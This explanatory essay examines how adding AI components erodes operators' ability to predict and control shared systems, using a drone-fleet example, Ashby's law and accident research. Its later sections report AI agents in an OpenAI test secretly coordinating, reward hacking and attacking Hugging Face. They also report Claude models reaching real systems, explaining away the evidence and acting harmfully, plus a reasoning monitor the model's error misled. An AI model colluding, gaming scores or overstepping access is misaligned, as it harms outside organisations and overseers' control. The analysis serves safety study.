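# How growing AI integration reduces operators' ability to predict and control human-machine systems

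## What operators need in order to predict and control a shared system

In a cooperative human-machine system, people and machines pursue a task together and each depends on what the other does. Examples include airliners, power-station control rooms, partly automated cars, clinics with diagnostic software and, more recently, software projects staffed by AI agents. The *operator* is the person who works with the system and whose job includes noticing problems and intervening.

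As AI is integrated into a system, machines take over more of the task, and engineers train much of the machines' behaviour instead of writing it down as rules. Both changes can make it harder for the operator to foresee what the whole system will do and to change it in time. Whether operators lose this ability is a separate question from whether the system's results get better or worse, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

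### One operator and six delivery drones

Consider a company that makes one operator responsible for six drones carrying parcels from a depot to addresses in a town.

To begin with, the drones have fixed autopilots. Each one holds its height and speed, follows a list of waypoints the operator entered, and returns to the depot when its battery falls to 30 percent. Engineers wrote every rule by hand, so an operator who knows the manual can usually predict what a drone will do next.

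The company then adds *AI components*, which are parts of the system whose behaviour comes from a trained model and not only from hand-written rules. A vision model picks a clear landing spot, a routing model picks the path from weather and air-traffic data, and a fault-diagnosis model estimates from vibration and battery signals whether a motor is about to fail. The operator still decides which drone takes which parcel.

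Later the company puts an AI agent in charge of coordination. An *AI agent* is an AI component that carries out many steps towards a goal and chooses its own intermediate actions. This agent's goal is to deliver the day's parcels on time. It assigns parcels to drones, reorders the stops, sends out a fresh drone when another runs low, and alerts the operator when it cannot resolve a problem. The operator is still responsible for all six drones. According to Jonas Lundberg, who studies joint control by people and automation, people in many kinds of control work commonly stay responsible for processes after automation has taken over some or all of the control, and the division of control keeps shifting.

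Each addition removes some work but also creates new needs. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate and therefore needs a way to direct where the dog leads. Similarly, the routing model frees the drone operator from planning paths, but the operator now needs a way to tell the model that a parade has just filled the high street.

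Johnson and colleagues call this interdependence, and they argue that a system must meet three requirements to support it. *Observability* is how well an operator can tell the system's current state from what it displays. *Predictability* is how well an operator can foresee what the system will do, including when it will fail. *Directability* is how easily an operator can change what the machine is doing or is set to do. Foreseeing failure matters a good deal because an operator who knows that the vision model nearly always finds a good landing spot, but not which surfaces cause it to make mistakes, can't predict which flights will need attention.

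Prediction also depends on what the operator knows. A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to explain and predict its behaviour. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, an operator's mental model includes how this type of drone behaves in wind, while their situation awareness includes knowing that drone 4 is in a crosswind now and will reach the river with little battery left. An operator can have either without the other. An operator is *out of the loop* when they have stopped acting on the process and have lost the awareness or skill needed to take over.

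### Supervising, sharing and trading control

People and machines can divide control in several ways, and what the operator needs in order to step in differs with each.

*Supervisory control* means setting goals for a machine and watching it. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan about operating a robot at a distance. The robot needed only enough autonomy to reach some goals by itself while a human supervisor set the intermediate ones. The drone operator supervises when entering six destinations, marking a no-fly area over the hospital and then watching six dots on a map.

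In *shared control*, the human and the machine act at the same time on the same thing. Suppose drone 2 is descending into a narrow courtyard. The operator moves a control stick, collision-avoidance software pushes against the stick when a wall comes near, and the drone's path results from both. Abbink and colleagues want each party to perceive directly how the other is shaping the action, without waiting to see where the vehicle ends up. Here, the operator feels the software's influence as force on the stick. Their definition also requires that either party be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes the software that adjusts rotor speeds throughout the descent, because no operator could make those adjustments fast enough by hand. A warning light doesn't qualify either, because it helps the operator perceive but leaves all the acting to the operator.

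In *traded control*, the machine and the operator take turns. For example, when the vision model finds no acceptable landing spot, drone 2 hovers, the operator flies the last twenty metres by hand, and the autopilot then resumes. Each transfer of control between them, in either direction, is a *handover*. Abbink and colleagues think trading may be the better choice where the operator has enough time to get back into the task, since the operator can safely attend to something else in between. They add that the system must recognise every situation that needs a human and announce it early enough. This is demanding because a robot's abilities vary with its surroundings, so the point at which it needs help can change quickly and without notice.

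With six drones, these arrangements overlap. While the operator flies drone 2 by hand, they are looking at a courtyard wall but still supervising the other five.

A second way to describe the division is by *degree of automation*, meaning how many stages of a task the machine performs and how independently. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses a widely used scheme from Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The fixed autopilots mostly carry out decisions that the operator has made. The vision, routing and fault-diagnosis models extend the automation into analysis and selection, and the agent covers all four stages for the whole fleet. Critics complain that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable.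 Defenders of the scales reply, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), that they at least give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning.

### Three meanings of controllability

For an operator, *controllability* is the degree to which they can bring the system to a wanted state, or stop it, in the time available. Engineers, standards bodies and AI risk theorists use "controllability" or "control" in senses that each leave out part of this.

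Control engineers ask whether inputs can steer the state. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it at a moment, such as the positions and speeds of the drones. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings it to any other state in finite time. A small case shows that this can fail even when every machine obeys perfectly. Let the six drones fly along one corridor, and let a single speed command $u$ go to all of them. The position $x_i$ of drone $i$ then changes at the rate

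$$\dot{x}_i = u \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 6.$$

For any two drones $i$ and $j$, the gap changes at the rate $\dot{x}_i - \dot{x}_j = u - u = 0$. The operator can move the whole row forwards or backwards, but no command can change the spacing between drones. Giving the six drones separate commands would solve this. The engineering definition is exact, but it doesn't cover whether a person could find the right inputs. It also allows any "finite time", which might be an hour when the battery has ten minutes left.

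The ISO/IEC technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for control, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. The controller acts through control points, which are the switches, functions or signal receivers where an instruction can enter. A handover passes those points from one controller to another. Intervention takes time and energy and has side effects. Under the specification, designers should keep all three within reasonable limits when control is transferred.

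Under the ISO/IEC specification, a drone whose condition nobody can determine counts as unsafe, even if it is flying well. The specification also allows the controller to be an authorised human "or another external agent". If the coordinating agent can read the state of all six drones and command each of them, the fleet could satisfy both conditions while the human operator has no usable control point. Complying with this concept of controllability therefore does not show that a person is in control.

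*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, as long as the goals are not foregone conclusions. The last condition excludes events like the sunrise, which happens reliably but which nobody controls. The definition is broad because a school teacher or a government can be in control without anything resembling a steering input. Watson and Brezovec, whose work the paper discusses, hold that outsiders can only perturb a complex system and never command it. The paper responds that someone who watches how a system behaves, and intervenes in ways that reliably lead to the desired outcome, does have control, though it is imperfect. An operator who works through an AI agent is in much the same position, since the operator sets limits and priorities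 and seldom steers a drone directly.

### Four conditions for being in control

Chin and colleagues break their definition down into four conditions, and control weakens when any of them fails.

To control a shared system, an operator must be able to set its goals and revise them when circumstances change. A drone operator who can enter the morning's deliveries but cannot cancel them when a storm arrives lacks the second ability.

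Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The operator or the software observes the drones, chooses a response, carries it out, and then observes the effect. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to argue that deciding well requires a model of the thing being controlled. An operator therefore needs a mental model for control as well as for prediction. Without one, the operator does not know what a command will lead to, and even a perfect display and command link are of little use.

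The third condition is *requisite variety*, the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. Ashby formulated it in 1956. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation, and only what it will do counts. A heating system powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard lacks the requisite variety if its settings never allow full power. Timing also matters. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard whose round leaves a door unwatched for two and a half minutes out of every three. An operator who checks six drones in turn, for thirty seconds each, leaves each drone unwatched for just as long.

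Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole system. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for parcels delivered and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel. An AI agent scored on the same record could score well while leaving parcels out in the rain. Parts can also work against each other. For example, the routing model may shorten flights by sending drones through gusty gaps between buildings, while the fault-diagnosis model keeps grounding the drones that come back strained.

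The last two conditions conflict, and much of the difficulty with AI integration starts with that conflict. A company that gives its drivers wide discretion can cope with more surprises, but the drivers also have more ways to depart from what the company wants. Tight rules have the opposite effects. Similarly, an agent that is free to reroute, delay and swap drones will get through a storm that fixed autopilots can't handle, but the operator has to foresee a wider range of things the fleet might do next.

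### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

A thrown spear is a good case of prediction without control. Flemisch and colleagues use the wooden spears found at Schöningen in Germany, some 300,000 years old, as an early example of a tool that can escape its user's influence before it takes effect. A skilled thrower knows roughly where the spear will land and can do nothing about it once it has left the hand. (Engineers would call the throw open-loop control, since no feedback from the flight reaches the thrower in time to matter.)

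Drones with fixed autopilots can end up in the same condition. Drone 5 loses its radio link and, as its rules require, flies straight back to the depot at sixty metres. The operator can predict where it will be at every second of the journey. If a builder has put up a seventy-metre crane on that line since morning, the operator can foresee the collision but cannot prevent it. ISO/IEC call this the *out of control state*, an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The specification lists interrupted communication among the causes.

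In the opposite case, the operator cannot reliably predict what the system will do, but a dependable override partly makes up for this. Flemisch and colleagues observe that people trained horses to behave as regularly as possible while knowing that the regularity had limits. The bit and reins let the rider influence an animal whose next move was never certain. A drone under the routing model can be similar. The operator may not know why it turned east or whether it will turn again, but a button that makes it land at once works well enough if the drone is over open fields. ISO/IEC similarly say that controllability can be important for systems that cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

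Control still depends partly on prediction. Stopping a system takes little prediction if it can always reach a safe state, but that depends on the situation. Pressing a drone's landing button is harmless over a field and dangerous over a motorway, so the operator must at least foresee where the drone will be a few seconds later. Steering takes far more prediction, because the operator has to forecast what each command will do in order to choose between them. Both also take time, so an operator with a working override may still use it too late. Flemisch and colleagues cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which trading programs, together with other factors, drove a sudden fall at a speed and scale that people could no longer manage.

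Knowing a system's rules does not guarantee that operators can predict its behavior. A chaos pendulum follows simple mechanical laws with no element of chance, yet people soon cannot practically forecast its motion, because tiny differences at certain points send it on a completely different course. Replacing every trained model in a complicated fleet with hand-written rules would therefore remove one source of surprise, but it would not be enough to make the fleet predictable.

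### Losing control while results improve

A coordinating agent can improve a drone fleet's service while leaving the operator with less control. Suppose the fleet delivered 90% of parcels on time with fixed autopilots, and the agent raises this to 97% with fewer damaged parcels. With the autopilots, the operator knew why drone 4 was over the river and could send it elsewhere. The agent revises the plan every few seconds, so by the time the operator has entered a change for drone 4, the agent has already replaced the plan the change was based on.

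Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They write $f(g, s) = \text{yes}$ when a system $s$ can reliably achieve a plausible goal $g$. An entity is in control of $g$ if it has such a system available, and it can control one goal without controlling another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. For example, a company may gain control of timely delivery while its operator loses control of individual routes. Giving up control of the routes may even be what makes the gain possible. Similarly, managers who closely restrict how skilled staff work can fail to get the result they want.

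Some losses of control stay small. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive on time, and a company that loses one truck can send another. But a skid can also end in a fatal crash, and a company can lose control of its deliveries if an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once. Simultaneous failure is a greater concern in the drone fleet now that one agent commands all six drones. Six separate autopilots seldom fail together, but a fault in the shared agent can reach every drone in the same minute.

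The on-time rate does not measure how much risk the company faces, because a week of good deliveries may only mean that nothing happened that required the operator. It also measures only success at the goal the agent already had, whereas control includes the ability to change that goal. The company could test this ability by telling the operator to keep all six drones away from a school, starting in two minutes, and timing how long the fleet takes to comply.

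## How added AI components multiply states and interactions

An operator can steer six drones away from a school at short notice only if they have a workable response for whatever the fleet is doing at the time. Each AI component the company adds increases the number of things the fleet might be doing, but it may also add responses that help keep the fleet on course. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, control depends on how the variety of available responses compares with the variety of situations they must handle, so an added component can make the fleet harder or easier to control.

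### Ashby's law

Ashby proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a two-player game. Player D, representing disturbances, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and R wants the same outcome every time. This is hard because no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R always picks the same column, each row D picks leads to a different outcome.

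Suppose the table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so R can use it to answer at most $c$ of the rows. R therefore ends up with at least $r/c$ different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, R ends up with at least three different outcomes, even with perfect play.

Ashby also proved a version in terms of *entropy*, written $H$ and measured in bits, which is the average uncertainty about something. For $N$ equally likely possibilities the entropy is $\log_2 N$, and it is lower if some possibilities are likelier than others. In this form the law is

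$$H(\text{outcomes}) \ge H(\text{disturbances}) - H(\text{responses}).$$

To prove it, write $D$, $R$ and $E$ for the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and $H(R \mid D)$ for how uncertain the response still is to someone who knows the disturbance. The joint uncertainty about $D$ and $R$ comes to the same total in either order:

$$H(D) + H(R \mid D) = H(R) + H(D \mid R).$$

The condition on the table becomes $H(E \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R)$, meaning that for a fixed response the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance. Hence

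$$H(D) + H(R \mid D) \le H(R) + H(E \mid R) = H(R, E) \le H(R) + H(E),$$

which rearranges to

$$H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R).$$

The simple form of the law follows when the disturbance fully determines the response, so that $H(R \mid D) = 0$. An operator who can't tell two faults apart, and always picks between two responses by tossing a coin, has an $H(R \mid D)$ of one bit. That bit of variety in their responses is noise and doesn't help regulate the system. Poor observability therefore weakens control even when the operator has many possible responses.

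No new device can overturn the law, as Ashby pointed out, because it concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible. But real systems may not meet its conditions. Some disturbances need no response because something absorbs them passively, as a tortoise's shell absorbs blows and a drone's heavy frame absorbs light gusts. If this buffering removes $K$ bits, the lower limit falls to $H(D) - H(R) - K$. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn warn in *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web) that people often quote a stronger law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. That version leaves out buffering and is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment of foods and poisons, although it can only speed up or slow down its random movements.

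### From three components to five

Suppose one drone's routing, vision and fault-diagnosis models each have four modes. The routing model, for instance, may be planning normally, working from old weather data, avoiding a restricted area or failing to find any route. These modes count as disturbances for the operator, who didn't choose them but has to deal with them. Together, the three models have $4^3 = 64$ joint modes. Adding an order-forecasting model and a charge-scheduling model, also with four modes each, raises the total to $4^5 = 1{,}024$.

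The number of pairs of components that could affect each other also rises from 3 to 10, since $n$ components form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The operator still has 16 distinct responses, or 4 bits.

| AI components | Joint modes | Entropy of modes | Pairs | Left unregulated with 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 6 bits | 3 | at least 2 bits (4 outcomes) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 | at least 6 bits (64 outcomes) |

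The operator wants one outcome, a drone flying safely to the right address. With five components, even ideal choices leave at least 64.

These figures assume that the components' modes are independent and equally likely, and that every joint mode needs its own response. But real components work normally most of the time. If each of the five works normally 97% of the time and spends 1% in each of its three fault modes, the entropy of the joint modes drops from 10 bits to about 1.2. That is well below the operator's 4 bits, so the law no longer rules out perfect regulation.

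The operator's 16 responses are now exactly enough for the case where everything works and the 15 cases where one component has one fault. Together these cases cover 99.15% of the time. The remaining 0.85%, about four minutes in an eight-hour shift, contains 1,008 joint modes, each combining two or more faults, for which the operator has no response. With three components, the uncovered time would be about one minute. An average such as entropy can therefore appear manageable while the number of rare combinations multiplies.

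The law also limits the rate of control. A regulator can do no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. In Ashby's example, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, a capacity of about 6.3 bits a second. A drone operator who can enter one of 16 commands every ten seconds has a capacity of 0.4 bits a second, and a better display won't raise it. This limit affects how many agents one person can supervise.

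### When components absorb more variety than they create

So far the calculation has counted only the disturbances that AI components add, leaving out those they help handle. A company installs a routing model because it responds to wind and traffic in more ways than a person could.

Suppose that wind, air traffic and blocked landing sites put a drone in one of 256 equally likely situations (8 bits). An operator with 4 bits of responses leaves at least 4 bits unregulated. A routing model that can choose among 64 routes adds 6 bits of responses, but its own modes add 2 bits of disturbance. The lower limit becomes $8 + 2 - 4 - 6 = 0$, so full regulation is now possible in principle. If the model's modes added 7 bits of disturbance, the limit would be 5 bits, which is worse than the 4 bits without the model. An added component therefore lowers the limit only if it absorbs more variety than it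 creates.

The model adds the full 6 bits only if it picks its routes to suit the situation and the operator's responses do not duplicate its choices. Chin and colleagues' distinction between what a system can do and what it will do applies here too. A model that could fly 64 routes but nearly always picks one of two adds little more than one bit.

The case for AI is stronger when the operator's job changes from countering disturbances to choosing targets. Ashby adds a controller to the game who tells the regulator, R, which outcome to aim for. If R regulates perfectly, the controller has complete control of the outcome and never handles a disturbance. An operator choosing among 16 delivery plans then needs only 4 bits to specify one, however stormy the day. On this argument, an AI agent that regulates well gives its operator more control over deliveries, as long as it accepts new targets.

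But good regulation also hides disturbances from the operator. Ashby observes that someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like outside. Likewise, an operator who sees only that parcels are arriving on time can't tell whether the agent has had little to correct or has used up nearly every spare drone. If the agent then runs out of responses, the operator has to deal with the whole disturbance at once.

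Lorin Hochstein, who writes about the reliability of software systems, raises a similar concern in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein discusses a proposal to let AI agents respond first when an online service breaks down and call a person only when the agents are stuck. Based on Ashby's law, Hochstein accepts that the agents' complexity lets them handle many kinds of fault, and expects them to fix many incidents. But Hochstein worries that they might keep trying to fix an incident that they can't. People would then arrive late and face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and agents that are still making changes. This is a forecast, and Hochstein reports no case of it.

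Designers can also add components to reduce variety. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having several agents do the same work and accepting the answer they agree on. If three agents each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But agents built on the same model may well fail on the same inputs, and if they always do, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

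### Coupling between components

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a real fleet. Two components are *coupled* when the state of one affects the other. Suppose that the routing and charging models are each in a fault mode 3% of the time. If they are independent, both are faulty together 0.09% of the time. If both read the same weather feed, and that feed fails 1% of the time and causes a fault in both, they are faulty together more than ten times as often. This coupling lowers the total entropy, since knowing one model's mode now helps predict the other's. But the fleet also spends less time in single faults, which the operator can handle, and more time in combined ones.

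Coupling can also cause trouble when no component is faulty. Suppose six drones have 60 parcels to deliver, ten each. The fault-diagnosis model detects strain in one motor and grounds that drone. The agent divides that drone's parcels among the other five, which now carry twelve each, fly longer and show more strain. The fault-diagnosis model grounds another, which leaves fifteen parcels for each of the remaining four, and then another, which leaves twenty for each of three. Both components are working as their designers intended, but the feedback between them keeps grounding drones, and an engineer who tested each component separately would not see this happen.

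Errors can also pass from one component to the next. If the fault-diagnosis model overestimates a battery's charge, the routing model plans a long flight and the agent adds a heavy parcel. The operator eventually sees an alert that drone 3 has no landing site within range, which looks like a routing problem. Correcting the route won't correct the battery estimate, so the next flight goes wrong too.

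The operator's commands also pass through these connections. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that a person's control of one node in a network of AI systems can weaken because the other nodes keep making their own decisions. If an operator grounds drone 4, for example, the agent may give its parcels and the same risky route to drone 5.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the general argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, and operators have little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone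 understands them. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow's critics pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained organisations run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Accident records can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's theory doesn't specify how often normal accidents should occur. The theory does imply that designers should examine combinations of parts as well as individual parts, which is also the purpose of hazard-analysis methods such as STPA.

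### Failures in teams of language-model agents

The best quantitative evidence on coupled AI components comes from systems in which several language-model agents split a task and message one another. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of such systems running on seven popular software frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports that they identified 14 kinds of failure and concluded that better underlying models alone would not eliminate them all. Even capable individuals can fail badly as a group if their organisation is flawed. *ToMAS* (2026), which builds a test for agents from these failures, puts the number of records at 1,642 and traces most of the failures to poor specifications and poor coordination, and fewer to weaknesses in the underlying model.

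An overlapping team had earlier run five frameworks on 150 tasks and asked experts to label what went wrong. According to the summary in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), some agents ignored their assigned role, some repeated finished work or lost track of earlier steps, and some checked results badly. The researchers then tried defining the roles more clearly and changing how the agents were organised, but neither was enough to fix the problem.

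According to *ToMAS*, agents that exchange messages successfully still often fail to combine what each of them knows. The paper also cites comparisons in which simpler systems generally beat teams of agents given the same budget. Sampling one model several times and keeping the best answer often did as well as a team or better.

These findings suggest that splitting work among agents doesn't automatically add useful variety. The studies measured whether the systems finished their tasks, so they don't show that operators lost control. The failures were collected in 2025 from systems built on much weaker models than those of late 2026, so the counts may not apply to newer systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) still finds that several causes often interact to produce a single failure, so it allows each failure to have more than one label.

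### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other during an OpenAI test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on a hard set of cybersecurity tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

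OpenAI had planned for 1,200 isolated agents, but it was running a system in which they shared one message board and 719,400 pairs of agents could interact. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached separately, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of theirs further down. METR could trace work back to that coordinator for nine of 30 randomly sampled agents.

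Mistakes spread in the same way. Agents had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scoring would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. The belief spread on the message board, and the agents spent much of their joint effort trying to get around the nonexistent check.

Interaction explains the scale of the incident better than it explains why the agents misbehaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several other causes. The company had reduced its safeguards for the test, and training had reinforced *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by completing a task in an unintended way. The agents rarely gave up, although no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also believes the habit of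 communicating carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. METR adds that nobody had designed the shared service to keep its users apart.

The operators in this incident also clearly acted on the wrong mental model. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the activity on 19 July. The staff had briefly stopped the communication by accident, but they had no reason to keep it stopped because they did not think of the agents as one connected system.

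### A test environment connected to real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic described a different kind of unforeseen combination. In four incidents, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests.

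Each run involved a single instance of a model, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, so the incidents provide no evidence about teams of agents. They arose from the interaction of a false instruction, an open connection and a model's persistent attempts to finish its task. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

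The models' own behaviour also mattered a great deal. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning called the internet a simulation. By September it judged instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and added clearer signs that the environment was real, the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The models behaved quite differently in a similar situation, so the misconfiguration does not fully explain the incidents.

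The incidents also show that testing can miss combinations of conditions. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Its checks before release did not reveal that misbehaviour this serious was possible.

### The control paradox

The natural response to all of this is to add monitoring. Liu and Xu argue that this can defeat its own purpose, and they call the problem a *control paradox*. People who can't follow an AI system add tools to monitor and explain it. These tools may be just as opaque as the system, and whoever is responsible then has to judge whether the combination of the two is under control. (Chin and colleagues use the same name, after the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, for the way that giving up control of details can help to secure a larger goal.)

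Adding a monitoring model with four modes to the drone would raise the number of joint modes from 1,024 to 4,096 and the number of component pairs from 10 to 15. But the monitor might also tell the operator which fault has occurred, so that they stop guessing and more of their 16 responses become useful. The monitor is worth having if this benefit outweighs the added complexity. Liu and Xu offer no measurements. Their paradox is best read as a warning about monitors that are complicated or that depend on the system they watch. A simple cut-off that lands a drone when its battery voltage drops too low has two states, so it adds at most one bit.

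Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true, repeating the model's error. This type of monitor did catch the other incidents that Anthropic tested, and the company's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Monitoring can therefore restore a good deal of control, as long as the monitors do not share the weaknesses of the models they monitor.

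A poor monitoring tool may be worse than none if people trust it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy, and that people may mistake an automatic label for a full explanation of a failure. Training overseers can help, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, concludes that they need more advanced skills when many models interact, because the resulting behaviour is hard to interpret.

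Investigators face the paradox too. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the OpenAI incident and only six days on site, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

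## Why people predict learned components badly

OpenAI's staff misjudged a whole collection of agents. People also misjudge single components, and did so long before engineers began training components on data. The best-studied cases come from airline cockpits.

### Surprises from autopilots with written rules

An *automation surprise* is something an automated system does that its user did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises among airline pilots in the 1990s. The autopilots followed rules that engineers had written, but they had many modes, and the same input could have different effects in different modes. An autopilot could also change mode without a direct command, often with no more notice than a new abbreviation on a display. *Mode confusion* means acting on a mistaken belief about which mode is active. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots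 had gaps in their knowledge of the modes, which became apparent mainly in unusual situations.

In July 2013 the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco, selected an autopilot mode that did not suit the approach and then pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a hold mode, shown on the display as "HOLD", in which it does not control speed. The pilot expected the automatic throttle to stop the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it would have in other modes. The aircraft lost speed and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

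*Ironies of artificial intelligence*, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023), cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Another review listed poor understanding of the automation among the biggest factors in such accidents and incidents. Both reviews looked only at flights that went wrong, so they don't show whether automation made flying safer overall. But they are good evidence that written rules alone don't make a machine predictable to its user.

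### No rules to look up

After the Asiana crash, investigators could find out what the throttle does in hold mode, but nobody can look up a trained component's behaviour in the same way. Endsley points out that machine learning produces no distinct rules to inspect, and even developers often don't know which features of a situation a component relies on. Operators have to learn from experience how it behaves.

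Suppose the drone operator watches the vision model choose 200 landing spots and notices that it never picks water. The model may have learned to avoid water, or it may have learned to avoid anything that reflects the sky. Both rules fit all 200 choices, but under the second the model would also reject a wet car park and accept a pond covered in duckweed. According to research that Endsley cites, people readily adopt very inaccurate mental models of AI systems and are slow to correct them.

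The duckweed is an example of a hidden limit. Trained components tend to do worse in conditions their training data did not cover, and companies often expect operators to compensate with their own judgement. Endsley argues that operators are badly placed to do this. The developers may not know the limits, and the operators, who usually had no part in the training, know even less. An operator's judgement is also not fully independent of the AI's recommendation, because people tend to start from it and then look for evidence that fits.

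Developers' own knowledge has not caught up since Endsley wrote. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers cannot yet guarantee that the most advanced systems will always behave as intended. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests such systems before release.

Another part of Endsley's argument is now out of date. In 2023 she wrote that AI was "still not that intelligent", that chatbots could only rephrase the information they held, and that AI would therefore not take over whole tasks from people. By December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI systems rivalled or surpassed human experts in a growing number of fields. This finding does not undermine her points about hidden rules and hidden limits, because she presents both as problems that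 get worse as AI becomes more capable.

Trained components can also behave differently when nothing in the situation has changed. A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, and in a long task a small early difference can change much of what follows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge 43 times. In nine of the runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched five of the 43 runs, picked at random, would have had a 29% chance of seeing none of those nine.

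### Updates that undo what operators have learned

The drone operator might still learn where the vision model goes wrong after enough landings, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Endsley notes that users may not be told that a system has changed, and that user training for AI systems is often lacking.

In experiments for *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people decide case by case whether to accept an AI system's recommendation. The participants learned from experience where the system tended to fail. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. If the new system made errors in cases that the old one had handled correctly, the person and the AI together could do worse than before.

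A more accurate model can lead to more bad landings if its errors shift to places the operator doesn't check. Suppose the vision model picks a good landing spot on 90 flights out of 100, and all ten of its errors involve wet roofs. The operator has learned this, so he checks every wet roof and catches all ten. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 95%. The new version makes no errors on wet roofs but makes five on gravel, which the old version always got right. The operator still checks only wet roofs, so he misses all five errors, and the number of bad landings rises from zero to five.

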